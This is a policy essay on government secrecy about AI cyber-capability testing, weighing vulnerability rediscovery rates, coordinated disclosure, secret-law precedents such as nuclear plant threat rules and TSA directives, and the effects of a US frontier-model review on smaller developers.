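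Kim and colleagues' benchmark follows the principle surprisingly closely. They published the targets, an abridged prompt and the judging procedure. The benchmark has no answer key to steal, because the models have to find flaws that nobody has listed. Of the defects the models found, 146 still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one tested. The method can be public, but those flaws need to stay confidential until someone fixes them.

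Another worry about disclosing thresholds is that developers will engineer around them. If a score of 63 makes a model a covered frontier model, a company can aim for 62. If it does this by removing some of the model's hacking ability, the threshold has made the public safer. If the model only performs worse on the test, the test is flawed, and hiding the threshold is a poor way to fix it. The threshold is also hard to hide. A developer who could choose its models' scores and learn which ones led to a designation could find a threshold on a hundred-point scale in at most seven submissions by halving the range each time. Real developers cannot tune scores so finely, but they can share what they learn with each other.

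Protecting a government's own cyber abilities is a stronger reason for secrecy. If NSA staff write a task from their own operations, the task shows how the NSA breaks into computers, and even its difficulty rating shows what the agency finds routine. The only good answer is to write the tests from other material. A columnist for Semafor argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. Unlike the other reasons, this one is about protecting the state's ability to attack, which sometimes depends on leaving flaws in everyone's software unfixed.

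Unpatched flaws are the obvious case for secrecy, and there is some data on how often attackers exploit flaws after publication. CyberScoop reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 publicly disclosed flaws found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. These figures are weak evidence about flaws published before anyone can fix them, but they suggest that orderly disclosure rarely leads to an attack. One warning sign is that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The drop may not mean much yet, because *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey with co-authors at NIST, found no noticeable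 change in the time from disclosure to attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying the lessons of software security to AI research as a whole. They were writing after OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear of mass-produced fake text, and critics responded with arguments from that field. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and deliver the fix through automatic updates. Much AI misuse exploits social habits instead. Criminals who cloned a chief executive's voice to get money out of his company relied on people's trust in a familiar voice, which can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

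They were writing about methods, though, and most of what a government learns from testing a model is not a method. They argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. That group may be large for a cloning technique, but it is small for the bare finding that a certain model writes good exploits, because anyone able to act on the finding could have tried the model. If the company has not released the model yet, the finding is mainly useful to thieves choosing which company to steal from.

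### How long a secret stays exclusive

To quantify the second premise, let r be the rediscovery rate, the yearly chance that someone else independently finds a given secret. If r is constant, the chance that no one else has found it after t years is (1 − r)^t.

Two studies from 2017 give very different values of r for software flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, examines more than 200 exploits that a private group of researchers developed between 2002 and 2016. The exploits used zero-day flaws, which have no published fix. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock.

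In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead counted how often different people reported the same flaw in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They first put the rate at 15 to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The revised version, from October 2017, puts it at 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

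| Estimate | Yearly rate | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 3 years | Half of the secrets gone after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 12 years |
| Herr and colleagues, revised, Chrome | 10.8% | 89% | 71% | 6 years |
| Herr and colleagues, revised, all software | 12.7% | 87% | 67% | 5 years |
| Herr and colleagues, original, low end | 15% | 85% | 61% | 4 years |
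| Herr and colleagues, original, high end | 20% | 80% | 51% | 3 years |
| Herr and colleagues, revised, Android | 21.9% | 78% | 48% | 3 years |

If RAND's figure is right, a flaw is fairly likely to stay secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* therefore concluded that prompt disclosure brings relatively little benefit if intelligence agencies' experience is similar. But by the revised figures of Herr and colleagues, about a third of flaws are no longer secret after three years.

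The gap arises partly because the studies covered different groups. RAND measured how often the public later found the same flaws as skilled private hunters, who may look for different flaws and use different techniques, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two people reported the same bug. A government's stock of flaws probably resembles RAND's sample more closely, which favours RAND's lower rate.

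Jason Healey of Columbia University pointed out to The Intercept (2017) that RAND recorded only discoveries that became public, while critics of government stockpiles fear that other states and criminals hold the same flaws in secret. The study by Herr and colleagues also misses secret discoveries, since criminals do not report the bugs they find. Both rates therefore probably understate how often other states or criminals know about a flaw that a government is withholding.

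The constant rate is also a simplification. Other people reported 13.9% of Android flaws again within a month, 20.2% within three months and 21.9% within a year. A flaw not reported again in the first three months had only about a 2% chance of being reported again in the next nine. That would make long-kept secrets safer than the formula implies. But part of the drop may come from how the data are gathered, because hardly anyone reports a bug once the patch is out.

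A government that holds many secrets should expect to lose some of them quickly. If it holds a hundred unknown flaws, it will lose about six in the first year at RAND's rate and about thirteen at the revised overall rate. Even at RAND's rate, the chance of keeping all hundred exclusive for a year is about 0.3%. A cyber benchmark of a hundred tasks built on unknown flaws would go stale at the same rate, which is slow enough for an agency to keep replacing the tasks, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle that secrets should be easy to change.

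### What AI does to the rate

All these figures date from when people found flaws by hand or with simple automated tools. AI has made the search easier, and several people who handle security reports noticed a change in 2026. A developer posting as wtarreau (2026) wrote in *Significant raise of reports* that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, and that it now received duplicates daily, which had "never happened before". Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws within the embargo period, the time a finder agrees to stay silent while the maintainer prepares a fix. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program,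 are reported more than once.

If a third were the yearly rate, only 30% of secrets would still be exclusive after three years. Bagnall's figure was an impression, and he did not say over what period the duplicates arrived. It also covers flaws that people report to Samba, which are probably easier to find than those an intelligence agency would want to keep.

Experiments suggest that how easily AI models can find a flaw depends heavily on the kind of software. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten cheap AI models, five of them open-weight, files containing flaws that an AI system had already found. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, 18 of which were in JavaScript or PHP, languages common on websites. Of the 11 flaws that every model missed, nine were in C, a language common in older and lower-level software. Several different models found more flaws together than one model run the same number of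 times, because the sets of flaws they missed only partly overlapped. This makes it harder to keep a flaw secret from attackers who use different models.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had restricted to selected partners because it was so good at finding such flaws. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight model Kimi K2 found none. A single value of r was always crude, and it now hides the difference between a flaw in a web form, which a cheap model may find quickly, and one deep in an operating system.

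### Secrets about what models can do

Some of what governments withhold concerns a model's abilities, so it is useful to know how long other models take to catch up. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight models with closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

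Suppose a government finds in January that a new closed model can carry out a certain kind of attack, and classifies the finding. Sometime between May and August, anyone may be able to download a model that can do the same. After that, classification hides little from attackers, who can test the open model themselves. Defenders who were not told in January will have lost months they could have used to prepare. Classification in the United States lasts ten years by default, which is 17 to 30 times as long as this lag of four to seven months.

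The lag could be longer for the most capable models. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was significantly less capable than the latest frontier models. The Decoder reports, however, that it beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In the Windows benchmark of Kim and colleagues, three open-weight models each found 13 to 19 flaws, while the closed flagships found 25 to 116. But Lbath and colleagues judged that open-weight models had matched earlier closed systems within months at finding flaws and proving them real without human help. Even if the true lag were twice AISI's longer figure, it would be fourteen months.

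### Telling the right people in private

A short period of secrecy is easier to defend if the right people get the information in time. Software security has a well-tested practice for this called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainer and waits, usually for 90 days, before publishing. The finder knows whom to tell, and the maintainer can write one patch that protects every user who installs it. The American review relies on a similar idea when it gives trusted partners early access to models, as does the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse.

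Bagnall gives another reason to keep this habit even though AI finds so many duplicates. Language models also make it easier to work out an attack from a patch or an announcement. If one supplier of a shared program releases its fix on Monday and another on Friday, attackers can use the first fix to target the second supplier's customers for most of the week. Suppliers therefore need to agree privately on a release date, even if the flaw is no longer much of a secret.

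Sharing a secret only with the people who need it is difficult when they are many or unknown. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 6% with six companies and about 99% with 500 hospitals. The 1% is invented, but any real percentage produces the same conflict between reaching everyone and keeping the secret. Telling the maintainer doesn't protect everyone at once either. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a large organisation's machines.

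Private warnings also need someone with the time to act on them. Pesoli (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI makes candidate flaws easy to find and leaves a shortage of people to review and release the fixes. The Linux security list had to bring in more maintainers to handle its reports. An agency that privately reports a thousand flaws to an open-source project has technically met the third premise, but the project may take a year to work through them.

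Private disclosure suits flaws because each has a maintainer whom officials can notify. It suits a threshold much less, because anyone building a large model might need to know it and the government has no list of these developers. Officials could sometimes publish a redacted version of what they disclose privately for everyone else.

### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can count errors that remain secret. Its defenders can point out that inspectors, rival agencies and cleared contractors read secret work, and that some of them know more than most outside critics. A company that sees its model's score also has good reason to complain if the score is wrong.

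Outside readers can catch errors that peer review misses, as happened with one of the rediscovery studies. Herr and colleagues put their paper through peer review in the winter of 2016–17 and circulated it again in March, but two mistakes came to light only after they published it in July. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained both that same month in *What You See Is What You Get*. Herr and colleagues had counted many Chrome duplicates as independent discoveries, although Google's testing software had filed them automatically. They had also claimed in the original abstract that rediscovered NSA flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew this claim, which rested on a thought experiment.

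If the study had been an internal memo, officials might have kept using the inflated figures for years. RAND's figure has never had the same kind of check because its data are not public. It may well be right, but readers have to take more of it on trust.

Secrecy also makes motives hard to judge. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, argues that the incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent questions: whether disclosure helps security, and whether it gives the discloser a competitive advantage. A company may hide a flaw because it fears attackers or because it fears losing customers. An agency has budgets and a reputation to protect, so its decision to withhold something is only weak evidence that publication would be dangerous.

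The Semafor columnist concedes the common objection that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but replies that in AI "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because the science of testing is young. If that is true, it strengthens the objection, because customers who hear that the government reviewed a model may assume the review was thorough, and they would see that it wasn't if the tests were published.

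### EternalBlue and China's reporting rule

The United States already has a procedure for this kind of decision about software flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), officials from several agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw the government has found or to keep it secret for use in spying and law enforcement. Under the VEP charter, which the White House published in November 2017, they consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could yield. These factors cover much of the first two premises.

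One such flaw was in the way Windows shares files. The NSA had an exploit for it, called EternalBlue, and had reportedly used it for more than five years. After someone obtained the exploit, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

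The rediscovery rate does not account for this loss, because the NSA lost the secret to a leak. If the formula includes a yearly chance of a leak, l, the chance that a secret is still exclusive after t years is ((1 − r)(1 − l))^t. With RAND's rediscovery rate r of 5.7% and an assumed l of 5%, that chance is 72% after three years, compared with 84% if leaks are ignored. The leaked exploit was also ready to use, so it helped people who could not have found the flaw or written the attack themselves.

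The Shadow Brokers' leak also contains some evidence of ordinary rediscovery. Herr and colleagues note that others had already found and patched one of the five serious flaws in it, but they rightly advise scepticism about a 20% rate based on five cases.

WannaCry gives only qualified support to the argument for disclosure. The NSA's private warning to Microsoft had worked as intended, and the patch had been available for 59 days. The victims were organisations that had not installed it or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it. If the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, there would have been fewer victims, and criminals would have had no polished exploit to copy. The public cannot know how much intelligence the country would have lost, and no outsider could challenge the NSA's choice while the agency was making it.

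China gives the state a much larger role. Under rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, companies that make network products must report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, usually long before a patch exists. The rules also restrict publication before a fix and forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. They encourage outside researchers to report to the state but do not require it. Even so, in December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division. One of the division's engineers had reported a critical flaw in the logging program Log4j to the American foundation that maintains it, and the company had not promptly told the ministry.

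The Chinese rule makes some sense as a defensive measure, because a ministry that receives every report can warn operators early. But the same reports would be just as useful to the state's own hackers, and foreign users of the software have no way to check where the reports go. The rule also weakens the second premise for every other government. If the NSA is keeping a flaw in a Chinese product secret and the manufacturer finds it, Chinese officials may know within two days, while the public record shows nothing. Healey said RAND had missed this kind of collision.

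GOLD EAGLE also gives the government knowledge of unpatched flaws, although companies join it voluntarily. The program's unpublished terms determine whether the NSA may use those flaws in its own operations.

### The five kinds of information

The four premises most strongly support withholding details of unpatched flaws and the tasks used in tests, but only until the flaw is patched or the task is stale. They give the least support to keeping a threshold secret. Risk findings and incident reports fall in between, because a single report can contain both a usable method of attack and a conclusion that would help attackers very little.

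| Information | Helps attackers more? | Hard to get another way? | Can those who need it hear privately? | Can secrecy avoid costly hidden errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or threshold | Slightly; gaming it does harm mainly when the test is poor | For a while; each known designation narrows it down | No; any developer may need it | Unlikely; outsiders cannot see that it is set wrongly |
| Test methods | Tasks: yes. Procedure and scoring: rarely | Tasks: yes, if new. Procedure: often not | Few people need the tasks; many need the procedure | Partly, if independent experts can check the tasks |
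| Risk findings | Working attack methods: yes. Scores: hardly | For months; AISI's estimate is four to seven, perhaps longer at the frontier | The developer: yes. Customers and most defenders: no | Unlikely; everyone who relies on the model shares the error |
| Incident details | Yes, while the weakness remains open | Doubtful; the attacker may already know | Known victims: yes. Others with the same weakness: often not | Only briefly; others may repeat the mistake |
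| Protective measures | Unpatched flaws: yes. General advice: no | Less and less, as AI tools find the same flaws | Usually; most flaws have a known maintainer | Usually, if a patch and publication follow soon |

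## Rules that the people they affect cannot read

Governments have little security reason to hide a threshold. An older objection to hiding one, unrelated to attackers, is that people should be able to read the rules that officials apply to them. Lawyers call rules withheld from the public "secret law." *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (Rudesill, 2015) found it in all three branches of the American government. Even Congress governs some national security programs through classified addenda to its reports, and by then public statutes had begun to refer to those addenda much more often.

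### What counts as secret law

Dakota Rudesill, a law professor, uses the term "secret law" for "legal authorities that require compliance" but that the government has classified or otherwise kept from the public, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Just Security's *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards* quotes a version of the definition that ends in "otherwise unpublished", so a document can qualify without being classified.

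For the AI review, this definition is both too wide and too narrow. It counts a rule as secret even if everyone who must obey it has a copy, and it leaves out non-binding norms that people follow because officials will treat them worse if they don't. A more useful definition of secret law is a norm that binds or steers conduct and that the people it affects cannot read. To avoid counting every private preference of an official as law, a norm steers conduct only when officials apply it generally and attach some benefit or burden to meeting it.

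Secret law differs from a secret fact that officials use in applying a public rule. A tax office, for example, publishes the rates but hides which returns it will audit, and an honest taxpayer can still work out what she owes. That suggests a test: if someone who has read everything public can work out what the rule requires of them, or how it classifies them, officials are hiding only a fact or a method.

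When officials show a rule to the people who must follow it but not to the public, those people still have fair warning, but the public loses control over the rule. A factory that receives a confidential security standard, for example, knows what to do, but its neighbours cannot judge whether the standard is strict enough. *Secret Law Revisited* (Nelson, 2019) distinguishes secrecy from obscurity. Hardly anyone reads the customs tariff on umbrellas, but it is obscure rather than secret because anyone may read it.

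### Why rules need publishing

The classic argument for officially publishing laws comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he invented a king called Rex who fails at lawmaking in eight ways. At one point Rex writes a code and promises to decide every case by it, but keeps its contents a state secret. Fuller concluded that a system that completely fails to publish its laws, or to meet any of his seven other requirements, is not a legal system at all.

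He knew that few people read statutes, but gave three reasons for publishing them anyway. First, the few who do read them set a pattern that others copy. Second, citizens can criticise a rule only if they know what it says. Third, without a published text, the public cannot tell when officials ignore their own rule. If the people who must follow a rule receive a copy but the public does not, only the first reason loses its force.

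The Freedom of Information Act already bars US agencies from adversely affecting anyone through a rule that they should have published in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, but did not. This protection does not cover a person who had "actual and timely notice" of the rule's terms.

Rudesill would allow some secret law, within limits. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), he suggests that the Justice Department could post a notice whenever it issues a new secret opinion, that Congress should see all secret law, and that such law should expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years. He would also rule out secret crimes. Jonathan Manes, in *Secret Law* (2018), proposes a statute to govern secret law and a presumption against it unless Congress has clearly authorised it.

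### The attack that nuclear plants must be able to defeat

American nuclear power plants must be able to defend themselves against an attack of a certain strength, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the design basis threat. The NRC publishes only an outline, which describes several well-trained attackers with automatic weapons who may have an insider's help and may use vehicle bombs or, since 2007, cyber attacks. It does not publish the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. Plant operators get those details because their guards have to train against them, and the NRC stages mock attacks at each plant at least every three years.

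The hidden numbers are part of the rule because they determine how many guards a plant needs. The operators, who must follow the rule, can read them, but the government withholds them from everyone else, including the people who live next to the plant.

In 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, the NRC strengthened the threat that plants must be able to defend against, and the industry saw a draft. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, found in 2006 that NRC staff had removed some weapons from the draft after the industry objected. The auditors said this created the appearance that the NRC had based the threat on what companies thought they could defend against rather than on what terrorists might use. People living near the plants had no chance to argue the other side, and Fuller's argument about criticism would lead us to expect problems of this kind.

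Critics could still argue about the published outline, because anyone could see that it left out attacks by aircraft. They sued the NRC over that omission and got a ruling in 2009, although they lost.

The NRC has kept the details secret for a good reason. Attackers who knew how many people a plant's guards train to fight could bring more, and the number would stay useful to them for years. This is probably the best case for hiding a number inside a rule, yet every operator is still told the number.

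### The airport rule in Gilmore v. Gonzales

On 4 July 2002 John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tried to fly to Washington without showing identification. He wanted to protest against the identification requirement. According to Judge Paez's opinion in *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), a Southwest clerk at the first airport thought the requirement was a federal aviation rule, a gate employee called it a government law, and a supervisor said it was the airline's own policy. At a second airport, a United security employee told Gilmore that the rule was in government directives he was not allowed to show him. The employee said the directives changed as often as weekly and differed from airport to airport.

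The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had issued the directive as "sensitive security information", a restricted category of unclassified information about transport security. Airlines had to obey the directive and could read it, but passengers could not. The government would not confirm in the trial court that the directive existed, although in 2004 the TSA announced that airlines had to ask for identification at check-in.

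After hearing argument, the appeal judges ordered the government to hand over the directive, which they read without Gilmore or his lawyers present. They upheld it, finding that it gave airline staff clear instructions and threatened nobody with prosecution. They also found that Gilmore had "actual notice" of what he had to do, even without seeing the text, because staff had told him that he must either show identification or accept a more thorough search.

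When Gilmore asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the Department of Justice also argued, in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (2006), that the relevant law was public all along, since it bars passengers from hijacking aircraft or carrying weapons onto them. In the department's view, the identity check was only a technique for catching people who break that law, like a profile that police use to spot drug couriers, and citizens have no right to advance notice of such techniques.

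This is a good argument about courier profiles, because an honest traveller can obey the drug laws without seeing one. It fits the airport rule badly, because the passenger himself had to do something and could not have learned what from any published law. The directive was secret law, though what the staff told passengers made the secrecy less severe.

Public descriptions of the rule suggest that spoken notice worked poorly. The Congressional Research Service (2004), which advises Congress, described the rule as requiring all passengers to produce photo identification before boarding an aircraft, bus or train, without mentioning the alternative of a search. In March 2006, two months after the court had relied on that alternative, the TSA's website reportedly said that a passenger "must present one form of photo identification". By September the site said that people without identification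 would face extra screening. Passengers could not check these statements against the directive, as the three judges could.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, EFF reported. EFF had filed a brief supporting Gilmore, arguing that Congress never meant to give agencies unchecked power to regulate the public with secret rules. In 2008 the TSA withdrew the option that had helped it win the case, announcing that it would turn away passengers who refused to identify themselves. Passengers who had lost their ID could still fly after extra checks. TeachPrivacy said the change seemed to be aimed at conscientious objectors such as Gilmore.

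Some of the law on airport identification is now public. TSA (2025) announced a final rule on enforcing the REAL ID Act, which sets standards for driving licences, and agencies that phase in enforcement must post their plans online. But *TSA issues new non-rules for REAL-ID*, published by the campaign group behind Papers, Please!, quotes the agency as saying that the rule does not otherwise affect its policies on identity verification. The procedure for people with no card therefore appears unchanged. Nothing forced the TSA to go further, because it had won in court, a statute allowed it to withhold the text, and most passengers carry identification and so had little reason to care.

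### The pipeline directives

The TSA also regulates pipelines. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led the Colonial Pipeline Company to shut down its operations, which caused panic at American petrol stations. The TSA responded with a directive that required about a hundred pipeline owners to report cyber incidents, appoint a coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. The government shared the contents of that directive, but it restricted a second, more demanding directive, issued in July, to people with a need to know, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021).

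The public got only an outline of the pipeline security directives. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2022), owners had to take specified protective measures, prepare a response plan, and have a third party review the design of their systems every year. Pipeline owners got the full text, but Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022) reported limits on sharing it with the contractors and vendors who often had to carry it out. Owners also found that many of the required measures, such as multi-factor authentication, did not suit much of the equipment built into their pipelines.

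In August, GPA Midstream (2021) and other trade associations complained to the TSA that it had skipped notice and comment, the usual procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and answers the public's objections. They believed that following it would have resolved many of the problems. Companies have an interest in milder rules, so their complaint alone proves little, but the TSA's later conduct supports it. In December 2021 it relaxed the deadlines for installing software patches after hearing from the industry, and in July 2022 it replaced the directive with one that it posted online.

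The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) lists four results that the new version requires: pipelines must keep running safely if the office network fails, and owners must control access, watch for intruders and install patches in good time. Each owner sets out its own measures in a plan that the TSA approves. TSA (2022) credited "extensive input" from the industry and federal partners. The notice does not explain why the agency made the text public, but the redesign is a likely reason, because an attacker learns almost nothing from a requirement to control access. The TSA also publishes the successor directive, *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), on its website.

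The TSA had treated railways differently from pipelines from the start. Under its regulations, all security directives are restricted by default, but the agency's head can publish one in the interest of public safety, as he did with two railway directives in December 2021. The pipeline rule stayed secret for another seven months under the same regulations, although the law did not require secrecy in either case.

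### The threshold and the framework

A developer who has read everything public about the American review still cannot tell whether its model is a covered frontier model, so the threshold is part of a rule rather than a secret fact. The test tasks are more like the courier profile, because they are used to find out whether a model meets the threshold. A developer who knew the threshold would not need to see them.

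Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered. This resembles the notice Gilmore got, except that airline staff told him what he could do to board. A company told only that its model is covered learns the outcome but not the rule used to decide it.

The nuclear case is the government's best precedent, since it also involves a secret number in a rule whose outline is public, but two differences weaken it. The NRC gives its number to everyone who has to meet it, while some of the companies that might cross the AI threshold have no way to learn it. The NRC's number would also help someone plan an attack, whereas an attacker who learned the AI threshold would find out only which models the NSA takes seriously, which he could mostly guess.

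The framework document looks more like the pipeline directive. Its reported contents, such as a 30-day review and a log of who uses the model, describe a procedure, and little of that would help a hacker. The companies that officials briefed in August have at least seen a version, but developers that were not briefed cannot read it.

Publishing the text might also achieve less than hoped, because it reportedly leaves its key terms undefined. Officials have almost as much discretion under a vague published rule as under a secret one, although critics could at least point out the missing definitions.

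| Part of the review | Who can read it | Who is affected but cannot | Secret law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | The officials who run the tests | Developers | No; a method of applying the rule |
| Threshold | Officials, and perhaps cleared company staff | Other developers near the frontier | Yes, if being covered has consequences |
| Framework text | Officials and the companies they briefed | Other developers, and customers | Yes for these groups, if it steers conduct |
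| Criteria for trusted partners | Unknown; there may be no written criteria | Organisations that want early access | Yes, if officials apply criteria; otherwise there is no rule at all |

Unwritten criteria would be no better than secret written ones. Before Rex wrote his secret code, he tried deciding each dispute as it came, and his subjects could find no pattern in his decisions.

Rudesill proposes a milder standard, and the threshold meets one part of it, because the public knows the threshold exists and can at least argue about it. It is not known whether Congress has seen it. The default classification period is ten years, more than twice the four years he suggests.

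### Is the review voluntary in practice?

The table does not show whether crossing the threshold has consequences, and without them the threshold is not a rule. The government can argue that a voluntary scheme contains no rule to publish. Because the order disclaims mandatory licensing, a developer that dislikes the terms can release its model without accepting them. One that wants to take part can ask what the terms are, much as a company learns the terms of a contract by negotiating it. Agencies do not normally have to publish such terms for people outside the negotiation.

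Case law partly supports this reply. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the TSA for amending airport security programs without public comment. Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More* explains that the court treated the amendment as a legislative rule, which normally requires notice and comment, because it imposed new and binding requirements. That reasoning would not apply to a framework that binds nobody.

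*Gilmore* is less helpful to the government. The judges held that Gilmore was free to walk away, but in the same opinion they held that the directive was an order which "imposes an obligation". Being able to decline therefore does not prove that there is no rule. The comparison is limited, because the TSA legally bound the airlines to enforce its directive, and nothing public shows that any company is legally bound to enforce the AI framework.

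Critics answer that the review is binding in practice. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), which the group filed with its lawsuit, argues that the executive branch now decides which companies may release advanced models, on what terms and to whom first. The memorandum was written to persuade a judge that the matter is urgent, and some of its claims have much stronger evidence than others.

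The evidence is thinnest for the fear that agencies will buy only from companies that submit their models. Ropes & Gray cites California's certification of AI vendors as an example of how a standard written for one purpose can shape a whole market, but that is a state program for state suppliers. No public document makes a federal contract depend on the NSA's review. Agencies advertise many contracts openly, so a written condition would probably have surfaced by now, though an unwritten preference might not have.

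Access decisions are a much better argument. Protect Democracy cites a CNBC report of 26 June that OpenAI limited new models to trusted partners at the government's request, which is firmer support than the bare allegation in its complaint. Arthur Rothrock, who founded the litigation-software company Legion LegalTech, declared in support of the motion that about a hundred organisations reportedly receive models early. That figure is second-hand, but whatever the true number, Legion does not know whether its competitors are among the recipients and has no way to apply.

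OpenAI may have voluntarily agreed to limit its customers, but the customers it left out did not. When officials help choose who can buy a product before its release, they give the chosen firms a commercial advantage, and the firms competing for it have an ordinary claim to know the standard. The government could argue that nobody has a right to buy a product before its release and that companies may sell to whom they like, but that applies only when a company chooses alone.

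Of the three levers, only export controls have legal force, and the government has already used them once, to suspend two Anthropic models in June. Rothrock says that Legion, which had built its product on frontier models, got no notice, and that the criteria were not disclosed in the directive or any public statement. But the suspension came seven weeks before agencies finished the framework, so it cannot have been a punishment for refusing to follow it. There is also no public evidence that an official has threatened a developer with export controls for declining a review. The suspension does show that the government can take a model off the market at very short notice. Even if no official ever mentioned this, a company's lawyers surely would before advising it to decline a review.

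The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a developer that skipped the review, released a covered model and faced no penalty. Outsiders could not recognise such a case, because they do not know which models are covered. The secrecy therefore weakens the government's own defence. If the scheme is voluntary, the government could prove it most easily by publishing the designations and the terms.

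On the public evidence, the government is right that no rule orders a developer to submit a model. But it is wrong to say there is nothing to publish, because its choice of trusted partners affects firms that never joined the scheme. The critics are right about access. Their case on export controls is plausible but unproven, and so far they have offered almost no evidence on procurement.

Protect Democracy's lawsuit asks for the framework's text but does not ask the court to strike anything down, so even a complete victory would not settle whether the framework binds anyone. Gilmore, by contrast, had asked the courts to strike down a rule because he could not read it. He had dropped his claim to see the text, and the Justice Department then held that against him.

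## What smaller developers lose, and what they do not

Claims that secrecy hurts smaller developers may refer to very different firms. A downstream developer builds a product on another company's model and needs to know whether that model will stay available. A company that trains its own models may come close to the NSA's threshold without knowing where it lies. A small supplier to the Pentagon has to meet security requirements but may never hear about the attacks that prompted them. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns downstream developers.

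### Firms that build on someone else's model

Arthur Rothrock's small company, Legion LegalTech, uses frontier models to draft court documents for lawyers. In his sworn *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), he says that Legion picks the best model for each task, such as research or drafting, and then tunes its instructions and tests to that model. Changing models halfway through a project sets the work back weeks.

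When the Commerce Department's June directive led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, two of Legion's engineers were working with the model, and Rothrock had four large projects under way. He found out about the directive because his access stopped, and he did not get it back for 18 days.

Legion sued the government on 23 June. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the directive aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export-control and emergency-powers law. The government withdrew the directive a week later and Legion dropped the case, so no judge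 ruled on these claims.

Rothrock's declaration, signed at the end of August, suggests less damage than the complaint did. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable 5, so its customers kept their service. It lost its best development tool for two and a half weeks. Rothrock calls this a "compounding competitive injury" but gives no figure for lost sales. Legion could also keep using other companies' models, though this would take some rework.

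His main complaint is that he can't plan. Customers with court deadlines ask whether the service could disappear overnight, and he has no answer. All of Legion's developers except Rothrock work in Canada, and the directive barred foreign nationals without distinguishing allies from adversaries. He does not know whether the framework contains a similar restriction, so he can't tell whether the people he is hiring will be allowed to use the tools.

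He might not find out even if the government published the framework. The June order rested on export controls, and the framework may not cover suspending a model that is already on sale. The government has also withheld its reasons for the order, and Legion would probably learn more from those.

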